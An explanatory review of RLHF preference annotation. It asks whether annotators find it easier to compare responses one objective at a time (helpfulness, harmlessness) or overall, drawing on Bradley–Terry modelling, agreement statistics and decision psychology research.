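# Comparing responses one objective at a time or overall: what annotators find easier, and what it means for preference data

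## What annotators are asked, and what "easier" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Paid workers, called annotators, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those marks, then use its predictions to train the first. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) now describes it as one of several training methods, alongside training on example answers and training on problems whose solutions a program can check. AI models now supply some of the judgements too, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest systems.

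A response can be good in one way and bad in another. A developer can ask annotators for one overall verdict, or for a separate verdict on each quality, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Several research groups have argued that separate verdicts are easier to give. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "easier".

### From a choice to a score

Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a scoring rule for most of what they want, such as a clear explanation or a kind condolence letter. Developers could pay people to write ideal answers instead, but that is harder work, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, gives this as the reason for collecting preferences.

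In outline, the procedure has four steps:

1. Developers pick a prompt, such as a question about removing wine from a carpet.
2. A language model, usually the one in training or a close relative, writes two responses to it.
3. An annotator reads both and labels the pair with a choice. Many interfaces offer a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers commonly reduce to a plain choice before training.
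4. Developers train a reward model on a large collection of these labels. It takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators don't check each score at this stage, so confusion in the labels can carry over to the finished model.

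The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Training minimises a loss, which for each comparison is

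$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If the vote splits evenly, the best gap is zero, whether nobody can tell the responses apart or half the annotators firmly prefer A for its detail and the other half firmly prefer B for its caution.

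### One question or several

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. An annotator could compare the two using either of two questionnaires.

| | Overall preference | Per-objective comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which response is better? | Which is more helpful? Which is less harmful? |
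| Answer for this pair | Depends on how the annotator weighs help against harm | The detailed answer is more helpful; the refusal is less harmful |
| What the developer keeps | One choice | Two choices |

Two responses form a *conflict pair* when each is better than the other on at least one objective. For other pairs, it matters much less whether annotators compare the responses one objective at a time or overall, because a response that is better on every objective should also be better overall.

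A dangerous request does not always produce a conflict pair. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels for a large set of response pairs and published some examples. In one, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to use an intermediary, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The warning won on both harmlessness and helpfulness. In another example, the user wants to break into a government database, and both responses describe how to do it with deceptive emails. The two labels favour different responses, although neither response is a refusal.

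The guidelines that Ji and colleagues gave their annotators distinguish helpfulness from safety. Helpfulness meant accuracy first, then how much relevant information a response gave and how well it followed the instructions. Safety was judged separately. The guidelines give the example of bomb-making instructions, which would do perfectly on the helpfulness tests if they were accurate and complete, and would be more dangerous for the same reason.

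Conflict pairs may be common. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scored the same responses from two public datasets with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The two models ranked a pair in the same order only about 26% of the time. Reward models rank a pair on even the slightest difference in score, so people who could call a tie would probably report fewer conflicts. Safety is also a central concern in both datasets, and the rate would presumably be different for questions where it matters less, such as how to remove a carpet stain.

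An overall preference on a conflict pair also doesn't show the annotator's reason. If an annotator picks the refusal, the developer cannot tell whether the detailed answer was too dangerous or just badly written. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) criticizes ordinary preference data for the same problem, and suggests recording both which response an annotator prefers and why.

The idea of splitting the question is older than its use in chatbots. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues proposed breaking an overall comparison into simpler ones. Their test case was self-driving cars, where passengers might compare two driving styles on comfort and then on speed. They expected "richer and more accurate feedback". For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), annotators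 sought help in some conversations and chose the more helpful response. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response. Each task named a single objective, whereas Dai and colleagues asked for both judgements of the same pair.

People often confuse this choice with the one between comparing and rating. In a comparison, the annotator judges two responses against each other, while in a rating, the annotator scores a single response, say 4 out of 5. Either method works with an overall question or a question about one objective. For example, an annotator can rate a response as a whole, or rate its helpfulness and then its harmlessness. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) lists both comparisons and ratings among the ways researchers have collected separate feedback for each objective. The graded scales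 add to the confusion because "B slightly better" is recorded in the dataset as a number from 1 to 5, which looks just like a rating.

The claim is about judging responses overall versus one objective at a time, so evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate does not bear on it. An experiment that tests overall comparisons against per-objective ratings changes both the scope and the format of the judgement, so its result is hard to attribute to either.

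### Three meanings of "easier"

Bhatia and colleagues wrote about simpler questions and more accurate answers, and Dai and colleagues about sparing annotators confusion. Testing such claims requires choosing what to measure, and researchers have measured effort, consistency and agreement.

In everyday use, an easier task is one that takes less effort. The simplest measure of effort is time, but times need careful interpretation because annotators spend much of their time reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) compared a plain choice between two long responses with a task in which annotators also highlighted the passages they liked and disliked. The plain choice took 419 seconds per pair, and the task with highlighting took 455, or 9% more. Similarly, asking two questions about each pair could take longer per pair than asking one, but less time per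 answer.

Researchers can also ask annotators how hard the work was. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate answers to medical questions, adapted a NASA workload survey and had annotators rate coarse and fine-grained versions of the task on mental demand, time pressure, stress and similar items. One annotator preferred judging sentence by sentence even though it was "more mentally demanding", because the judgements had more depth. Annotators can evidently prefer a version of the task that they find harder.

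Consistency means that the same person, judging the same pair again, makes the same choice. It matters because reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, while people's preferences drift (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). The standard measure is a test–retest check, in which researchers bring back some items after a delay and count how many choices repeat. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that this is slow and expensive, and that tired or careless annotators can distort the results.

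Overall preferences can be inconsistent by this measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of chatbot responses again, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same response 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the study has no per-objective figure for comparison.

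The simplest measure of agreement is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators make the same choice. It is sensitive to details of the questionnaire. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) had two groups of annotators judge 209 pairs, with "same quality" as a permitted answer. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs. Excluding ties raised the figure to 77%, even though the judgments were the same.

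Chance also inflates the agreement rate. Two people who flip coins between two options will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce, given how often each person uses each option:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each with a refusal and a detailed answer, and agree on 80. If each annotator picks the refusal half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each picks the refusal 90 times, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to −0.11, slightly worse than chance. But if the researchers shuffle the responses and count choices of "left" and "right" instead, chance agreement returns to about 50% and kappa to about 0.6, even though the judgements are the same.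 A kappa value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which categories were used to calculate it.

Kappa values are also safer to compare than the verbal labels that often accompany them. Many papers take these labels from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) uses it to call 0.53 "moderate" and 0.87 "almost perfect". *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also uses "moderate", for values from 0.31 to 0.41, but most of that range is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

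Annotators can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two responses were in form, in meaning and overall, on a five-point scale. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa that suits graded scales and allows for annotators who saw different items. Alpha was 0.61 for form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning. When annotators later saw some pairs again in reverse order, every rating fell within a point of the original. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, but it suggests that annotators were fairly steady in their own views and differed from one another. They agreed more about form than about overall similarity, but slightly less about meaning, so asking about a single quality did not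 guarantee better agreement. The study measured similarity rather than preference, so its results are only suggestive for preference data.

Few studies collect all three measures. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) did, recording agreement between annotators, repeat judgements after a week, and both time and reported difficulty. But it had only five annotators per group, and it compared formats for expressing a preference, such as a plain choice and a five-point scale. It did not compare overall questions with per-objective ones.

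None of these measures shows that a judgement is right. For example, annotators told to choose the longer response would be quick, consistent and nearly unanimous, but their labels would be close to useless.

Annotators can also agree more without finding the task easier. Suppose two annotators compare responses to the serial-killer prompt and others like it, and one always puts safety first while the other always puts completeness first. Both decide quickly and would decide the same way next week, but they disagree every time about which response is better. If asked separately about helpfulness and harmlessness, they could agree on both questions without finding the work any easier. This possibility matters when interpreting the experiment in which Dai and colleagues compared agreement under the two questionnaires.

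## Why an overall preference is harder to form

An annotator who always puts safety first can choose easily, even on a conflict pair. Most people don't have such a fixed rule, so for each pair they have to work out how much of one quality they would give up for another.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A describes a thorough method that uses a strong solvent, and doesn't mention opening a window. Response B suggests cold water and a cloth. To form an overall preference carefully, an annotator would have to:

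1. Notice which qualities matter, such as whether the method would work and whether the fumes could hurt anyone.
2. Judge the difference on each quality. A is a good deal more helpful, and B is somewhat safer.
3. Put the differences on a common scale, so that it makes sense to set a cleaner carpet against a coughing fit.
4. Weigh them by how much each quality should count.
5. Choose the response that comes out ahead.

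A per-objective comparison stops after the second step. The question names the quality, so the annotator also has less to notice and only has to decide which response is better on that quality, for example "A is more helpful." An overall preference on this pair also depends on how large the differences are, since a large gain in helpfulness might outweigh a small loss in safety.

If B were both safer and more helpful (economists call this dominance), the annotator could skip the third and fourth steps. The extra work is therefore needed mainly for conflict pairs, where the two objectives favor different responses.

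Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1989), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, proposed measuring the mental effort of a choice by counting elementary operations, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) divide a fully weighted choice into similar steps and say that it "requires great mental effort". On a rough count, weighing two responses on two qualities takes 13 operations: six readings (four values and two weights), four multiplications, two additions and a comparison. Answering a separate question about each quality takes six: four readings and two comparisons. The count leaves out reading the responses, which is the same work either way and may well take most of the time.

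### What people do instead of weighing

People rarely do all that arithmetic. Psychologists have studied their shortcuts for decades, though often in tasks quite unlike comparing two responses.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people replace complex judgements with "simpler judgmental operations". In one of their examples, people read about Steve, a shy and tidy man, and judge how likely he is to be a librarian. They go by how closely he resembles a typical librarian and neglect how many more farmers there are than librarians. The article covers estimating probabilities and predicting quantities, but not choosing between options that have different strengths.

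In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman described a broader version of the idea, which he and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution. A person asked about one attribute answers with a related one that comes to mind more easily. He gave the example of a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students judged their lives as a whole by their love lives.

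"Which response is better?" resembles the question "How happy are you with your life in general?" Both cover many things, and neither comes with a rule for combining them. The parallel is only suggestive, because the happiness question calls for a rating rather than a comparison. Still, an annotator who means to judge overall quality might judge length or politeness instead.

According to Kahneman, when people substitute an easier question for a hard one, the answer comes to mind almost effortlessly and with high confidence, and they don't notice that they have answered a different question. Annotators who do this might therefore finish quickly and report that the overall question was easy, even though forming an overall preference properly can be hard.

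Splitting the question doesn't necessarily prevent this. Kahneman also describes a study in which people judged 37 public causes on importance, political support, how much they would donate and the moral satisfaction of contributing. The four rankings were very similar. He suggests people answered all four questions from the same emotional reaction. An annotator who dislikes a response could likewise mark it down on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

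A second line of research concerns whether people have an overall preference before someone asks for it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering. Some of the best-known evidence compares choosing with pricing. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered one bet with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and another with a 2/12 chance of winning 79. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one. These reversals show that the format of a question can change the answer. However, annotators make choices under both questionnaires, so the reversals have little to do with asking about each objective separately.

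Slovic's experiments on evenly matched options are closer to annotation. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, describe one that used gift packages of cash and coupons. Participants first filled in a missing amount to make two packages equally attractive. For example, a participant might decide that $10 in cash with $32 of coupons was worth the same as $20 in cash with $18 of coupons. A week later they chose between the two packages and said whether cash or coupons mattered more to them. Of the participants, 88% chose the package with more of whichever they considered more important. If the packages had been equally attractive to them, their choices should have been close to random.

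The same tendency can reverse which option most people favour. In another problem that Slovic discusses, one road-safety programme saved more lives than another but cost more per life saved. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. Slovic argues that choosing encourages people to take whichever option is better on the most important quality and ignore the rest. This is easier than working out a trade-off, and easier to defend afterwards.

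Annotators could well judge conflict pairs by a single objective. Someone who thinks safety matters most may pick the safer response even when the danger is small and that response is useless. The developer would then have an "overall" label that reflects only one objective, and wouldn't know which one. This shortcut needn't reduce agreement, because annotators will agree quite well if most of them consider the same quality most important.

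The wording of an overall question can also affect the answer. Shafir and colleagues describe a custody case in which one parent was average in every respect. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also health problems and a lot of work travel. When participants were asked which parent should get custody, 64% picked the second parent, but so did 55% of a different group asked which parent should be denied custody. If the questions were equivalent, those figures would add up to 100%. The usual explanation is that people look for strengths when choosing and for flaws when rejecting. Annotators might similarly pick a response with striking strengths and striking flaws both when asked which response is better and when asked which is worse.

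### Avoiding the choice, or making it badly

People may also try to avoid a difficult choice. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, reported that people were more likely to postpone a decision or look for other options when conflict was high. In the experiments that Shafir and colleagues summarise, some participants chose between a gamble with better odds and one with a larger prize, while others chose between two gambles with the same odds, one of which paid a dollar more. Participants could also pay $1 to add a third gamble. A parallel version used student apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus. On average, participants asked for another option 64% of the time when the two on offer involved a trade-off, and 40% when one dominated the other.

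In a hypothetical shopping problem, 46% of participants preferred to wait when a shop offered a cheap CD player and a better, more expensive one, both at good prices. Only 24% preferred to wait when the second player was worse and more expensive than the first.

These are choices between options with competing strengths, so they resemble annotation more than probability estimates do. But the effect may not be real. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that the results cast doubt on the earlier findings, which Simonson had helped promote in a 1993 review he co-wrote. Even if the effect is real, deferral would be an awkward measure for preference data because many annotation interfaces require a choice.

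There is better evidence that trade-offs make choices less reliable. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) used large sets of choices between two options to measure how often people chose differently when a problem was repeated. Inconsistent choices were 15 percentage points more common for problems with the most severe trade-offs than for those with the mildest. Trade-offs also predicted longer response times, less confidence and more errors. How close the options were in overall value could not fully explain the pattern.

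Shubatt and Yang use phone plans as an example. A plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is obviously better for most people than one at $10.95 and $4.45. It is harder to say whether a plan at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is better than the $11 plan. Shubatt and Yang give two reasons for the difficulty. People may be unsure how much each feature matters, and even when they know, they may find it hard to add up the advantages and disadvantages. Personal taste was not the only cause, because some of the data came from choices in which the experimenters had fixed what the goods were worth.

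Shubatt and Yang's work is the most relevant of this research to the claim about annotators, because it concerns comparisons and covers both effort and consistency. But in these choices they varied only the options, and participants always had to pick the better one overall. Their results suggest that conflict pairs are harder to judge overall than other pairs, but don't show how much annotators would gain from judging one quality at a time.

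### A worked example

Asking about each objective separately could raise agreement among annotators even if the separate questions were no easier to answer. As a simple model, suppose response A beats response B by 2 on helpfulness and loses by 2 on harmlessness. Every annotator sees the same two gaps, and each answer includes random noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

On helpfulness, the share of annotators who choose A is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. On harmlessness, 88% choose B. Two annotators agree if both give the more common answer or both give the less common one:

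$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79$$

For an overall preference, let each annotator give helpfulness a weight $w$ and harmlessness a weight $1-w$. The overall gap between A and B is then

$$\Delta = 2w - 2(1-w) = 4w - 2$$

Half the annotators care more about helpfulness and use $w = 0.75$. For them the gap is 1, and they choose A 73% of the time. The other half use $w = 0.25$, so their gap is −1 and they choose A 27% of the time. Overall the votes split evenly, and two annotators picked at random agree 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

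| Pair and question | More common answer | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict pair, one objective | 88% | 79% |
| Conflict pair, overall, everyone uses $w = 0.75$ | 73% | 61% |
| Conflict pair, overall, half use 0.75 and half use 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| A ahead by 2 on both objectives, overall | 88% | 79% |

Different weights explain only part of the drop in agreement from 79% to 50%. Agreement would fall to 61% even if everyone used the same weights, because A's lead on helpfulness and its deficit on harmlessness partly cancel, and noise can more easily reverse the smaller difference that remains. A single annotator would also repeat an earlier overall choice 61% of the time if the noise were independent each time. The model therefore predicts that, on this pair, separate questions would make each annotator more consistent as well as increase agreement between annotators.

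When A leads by 2 on both objectives, the overall gap is 2 whatever the weights, and agreement is 79% for either kind of question. So the model predicts that asking about one objective at a time raises agreement only on conflict pairs, and the gain for a dataset depends on its share of them. If a quarter of the pairs were conflict pairs like this one and A led by 2 on both objectives in the rest, overall agreement would average 72%, 7 points below the per-objective figure. If three quarters were conflict pairs, it would average 57%, 22 points below.

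The most important assumption is that the noise is equally large in both kinds of question. If objectives were vague enough to double the noise in per-objective answers, agreement on each objective would fall from 79% to 61%. Separate questions would still produce higher agreement than the overall question on the conflict pair, but lower agreement on the pair where A leads on both objectives.

Shubatt and Yang's results suggest that the assumption fails in the other direction, at least on conflict pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reliability of a choice depends only on the gap in overall value. In theirs, ease of comparison rises with the ratio

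$$\frac{|v_A - v_B|}{d(A,B)}$$

where the numerator is that gap and $d$ measures how different the options are. Suppose $d$ is the sum of the weighted differences, ignoring their signs. For an annotator with $w = 0.75$, the conflict pair has a gap of 1 and a distance of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the ratio is 0.5. If A leads on both objectives, or if the annotator considers only one, the ratio is 1, the highest possible value. Extra noise on the conflict pair would leave agreement across the whole group at 50%, because the votes would still split evenly. But it would make each annotator less consistent. Doubling the noise would cut the rate of repeated overall choices from 61% to 53%.

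It also matters that the model adds noise only once, to the final answer. If annotators instead misjudged helpfulness and harmlessness independently, some of the errors would cancel when they combined the two. On the pair where A leads on both objectives, overall agreement would then rise to roughly 86%, higher than for either objective alone.

The model also assumes that annotators weigh helpfulness against safety. If they all took Slovic's shortcut and picked the safer response, they would agree on the conflict pair 79% of the time, and asking separate questions would not increase agreement. Separate questions would still give the developer a helpfulness label, which the overall question does not provide.

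### How researchers have made the case

Researchers who collect preference data have usually given the advantage of simpler questions as a reason for their method, not as a finding. Bhatia and colleagues wrote that separate comparisons give more accurate feedback because people fall back on simple heuristics when a question is complicated. They cited Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, but given the 1974 article's subject, Kahneman's later account of attribute substitution would support the point better. Bhatia and colleagues also had a mathematical motive, which was that separate data are easier to model. An assumption about how preferences behave can hold for comfort and for speed separately but fail for the overall preference.

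In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked with models that answer questions about images, where a good response is often long and detailed. They wrote that when each response has its own advantages and flaws, annotators usually cannot agree on an overall ranking. They called this "annotation ambiguity" and blamed it for poor labels in existing datasets, but did not report an agreement rate to support this.

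Their annotators corrected the false statements in a response, which produced a better version to compare with the original. With 1,400 such examples, they reduced the model's rate of invented content by 34.8%. This supports precise feedback in general, but they didn't ask annotators about separate objectives, so it doesn't show that comparing responses one objective at a time would have worked as well.

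Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply Slovic's work directly to annotation. They argue that annotators often construct a preference on the spot, especially for unfamiliar or value-laden questions, and that developers then treat it as a settled view. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They don't limit the problem to overall judgements. In one dataset of harm ratings, which cover a single objective but aren't comparisons, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators can also interpret a word like "helpful" in different ways.

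None of these papers shows how much disagreement comes from weighing, but *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough indication. Three annotators re-judged 160 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and explained their answers. They were asked to consider both qualities but were not given strict definitions of either. The researchers then sorted the low-agreement cases by cause, attributing 29% to different criteria, 28% to questions that were largely a matter of taste, such as travel recommendations, and 37% to different thresholds, where annotators agreed about what the responses contained but not about how much it mattered.

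The 29% includes disagreements over how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness and over style, such as whether a response should answer at once or ask a follow-up question first. Asking about each objective separately might remove some of these disagreements. It would do less about thresholds, because two annotators judging only helpfulness can still disagree about how serious a flaw is. However, the answer options may partly explain the 37% attributed to thresholds. Annotators could mark both responses as good or both as bad, and in most threshold cases at least one annotator did so while another preferred one response. If they had been forced to choose, some of them might have picked the same response.

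## Experiments on separate and overall judgement outside AI

The psychologist Roger Shepard made a similar claim in 1964. He wrote that people probably have little difficulty judging options on any one quality, but that their ability to weigh all the qualities at once is "likely to be less impressive". Cho (1992) quotes this passage at the start of a thesis that tests the idea, *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*.

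Since the 1970s, researchers have compared overall judgement with *decomposed judgement*, in which people judge each part or quality separately and a fixed rule, often a weighted average, combines their answers. Most of these researchers collected ratings, so their results don't apply directly to annotators who choose between two responses.

### Judgements with a right answer

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, measured how accurately 151 students estimated quantities such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions, such as the size of the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker used, and simple arithmetic combined their answers into an estimate.

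The researchers ran 13 comparisons across three groups of students. The decomposed estimates were significantly more accurate in nine and less accurate in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. The two methods were about equally accurate on an easier question about the number of American families.

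MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later narrowed the claim by reanalysing two published studies. Decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain quantities, but not on six other problems. Comparing two responses is probably more like those six, since annotators don't have to estimate extremely large numbers.

*Holistic Review in Race-Conscious University Admissions* (Arkes and Dent, 2020), a law article critical of overall ratings, describes a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine, student admissions, sales and other fields. Predictions made by combining separate scores with a formula were more accurate than intuitive overall predictions in about 46% of the studies, equally accurate in 48% and less accurate in 6%.

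In one example, a psychology department's overall ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with how well the students did in their first year. A formula using grades, a test score and the quality of each student's previous college reached 0.38. But the admissions committee hadn't supplied those three numbers by answering separate questions, so the result is good evidence for combining measures with a formula and little evidence about whether people judge better one quality at a time.

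### Agreement between raters

Researchers have had to assess judgements of quality mainly by agreement and consistency, because no reference source gives correct answers to questions such as how to trade off helpfulness and safety.

The best-known test on material that resembles written responses is Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. It followed a dispute over grant proposals, in which the US National Institutes of Health refused to have reviewers rate each criterion separately because nobody had tried the method on scientific work. In the first of two experiments, participants rated talks at scientific conventions. Some gave each talk a single overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria.

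Separate ratings produced higher inter-rater reliability (closer agreement between different people's ratings) in four of the six sessions. Three of those four differences were statistically significant, as was the difference across all sessions combined. In the second experiment, where participants rated posters, separate ratings were again more reliable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

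Arkes and colleagues also found that the separate ratings had a smaller variance in 35 of the 43 sessions where they compared the two methods. This is weaker evidence than the reliability figures, because an average of five ratings tends to vary less than a single rating even if the raters are no better at telling good talks from bad ones.

An older experiment found a benefit for agreement but not for consistency. Cornelius and Lyness, in *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, published in 1980, had 115 people evaluate their own jobs on 13 scales, then do so again three to eight weeks later. They used three methods:

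- People rated the job as a whole on each scale.
- People rated every task in the job on each scale, and a formula calculated the ratings for the whole job.
- People rated every task, then gave their own ratings for the whole job.

The formula improved agreement between people in the same job. But simple overall ratings were about as stable over time, with a correlation of about 0.80 between sessions, compared with 0.82 for the formula. They also matched the ratings of supervisors and professional job analysts as well as the formula's ratings did.

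A shared formula could easily produce this pattern, because giving everyone the same weights removes disagreements between people but not a person's own inconsistency.

Rating the tasks and then the whole job was the worst method on every measure, with a correlation between sessions of only about 0.60. This is a reason, though not a strong one, for developers to avoid asking annotators for separate verdicts and then an overall one. A job can involve a long list of tasks, and rating each of them on 13 scales is far more tiring than answering two questions about a pair of responses. Cornelius and Lyness also divided the job into tasks rather than qualities, which is more like judging a response sentence by sentence than judging its helpfulness and harmlessness.

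### Why combining ratings reduces error

Averaging several ratings can make a score more reliable even if no single rating is. Suppose that an overall rating equals an option's true value plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Someone else rates $n$ qualities separately, each with an error of the same variance, and the score is the simple average. If any two of the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in the score is

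$$\sigma^2_{\text{score}} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

| Qualities rated | Error variance if errors are independent | Error variance if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 12 | 8% | 54% |

If two options are truly half a point apart and overall ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, those ratings put the options in the right order 64% of the time. Averaging five separate ratings raises that to 79% if their errors are independent, and to 68% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

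The calculation assumes that one quality is as hard to rate as the whole. The improvement comes from collecting more ratings, so it isn't evidence that the separate questions are easier. Averaging five overall ratings from five people would reduce random error in the same way.

The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Teachers marking essays sometimes let good spelling raise their opinion of everything else, which psychologists call a halo effect. Kahneman's study of public causes suggests that annotators' errors on helpfulness and harmlessness could be linked in the same way. If the errors had a correlation of 1, averaging would not reduce them. Cho cites Pitz and colleagues' warning that judgements of single qualities may be easier but still contain the same kinds of error as overall judgements.

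Leaving a quality out of the questionnaire causes a larger error. Suppose five qualities should count equally, but one is missing. If the better of the two options above leads by 3 points on that quality, the omission takes 0.6 of a point off its advantage, and the worse option scores higher. People could repeat the exercise with perfect consistency and get the wrong order every time.

Unequal weights reduce the benefit too. If errors are independent, the score's variance is $\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the weight on quality $j$. Half the original variance remains with two equally weighted qualities, but 82% remains with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because the score then depends almost entirely on one rating.

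Finally, the way a questionnaire divides up qualities can distort their weights. In an experiment that Cho describes, people weighted the features of cars. Some weighted cost per mile as one feature, while others weighted depreciation and yearly running costs separately. The second group gave its two features more weight in total than the first group gave cost per mile. Similarly, a questionnaire with three questions about safety and one about helpfulness could tilt the result towards safety, especially if the developer averages the answers.

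### Making the same judgement twice

Several researchers have tested whether decomposed judgements are more consistent than overall ones when people repeat them. Their results depend a good deal on how they measured consistency.

In *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992), two groups evaluated options both overall and one attribute at a time, then repeated the evaluations later. The options had three attributes for one group and five for the other. In both groups, the decomposed judgements had significantly less random error than the overall ones. The number of attributes made no significant difference, as we would expect from the table above if the errors were moderately correlated.

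Cho varied the number of attributes more widely. Participants evaluated six hypothetical jobs at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes, and repeated the task two weeks later. When participants rated more attributes, a job's score changed less between sessions, but each increase in detail helped less than the one before. The correlation between a participant's two sets of scores did not improve significantly.

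These two results are compatible. Suppose a participant's overall ratings run from 2 to 9, while the averages of their separate ratings run only from 4 to 7. The averages will change less between sessions because their range is narrower. But the real differences between the jobs shrink too, so the ranking is not necessarily steadier. Cho concluded that decomposition may not make people's order of preference more consistent.

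An annotator who picks one of two responses reports only which one they prefer, so the correlation is the more relevant result for preference data. That result isn't conclusive, because a correlation across six jobs is imprecise and the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

Other studies found similarly mixed results. In *How much information is too much?* (Fernandez, 2006), participants repeated their judgements after a week. Decomposition had a partial advantage on a measure of the distance between the two sets of values, but overall judgement did better on a measure related to correlation. The principle that decomposing a judgement helps is usually called "divide and conquer". *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997) reports that how widely this principle holds depends on the choice of measure.

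Osvaldo Morera and David Budescu's work is especially relevant because one of their methods, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, is close to asking annotators for graded comparisons on each objective. People compare options two at a time on each attribute and say how strongly they favour one. They also compare the attributes with each other to set the weights.

Morera and Budescu (1998) studied this comparison technique and a rating technique in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*. For the comparison technique, the results went against the divide-and-conquer principle when they measured stability over time by rank order. For the rating technique, they used a linear measure to test the prediction that decomposition matters more as decisions become more complex, and the trends went against it.

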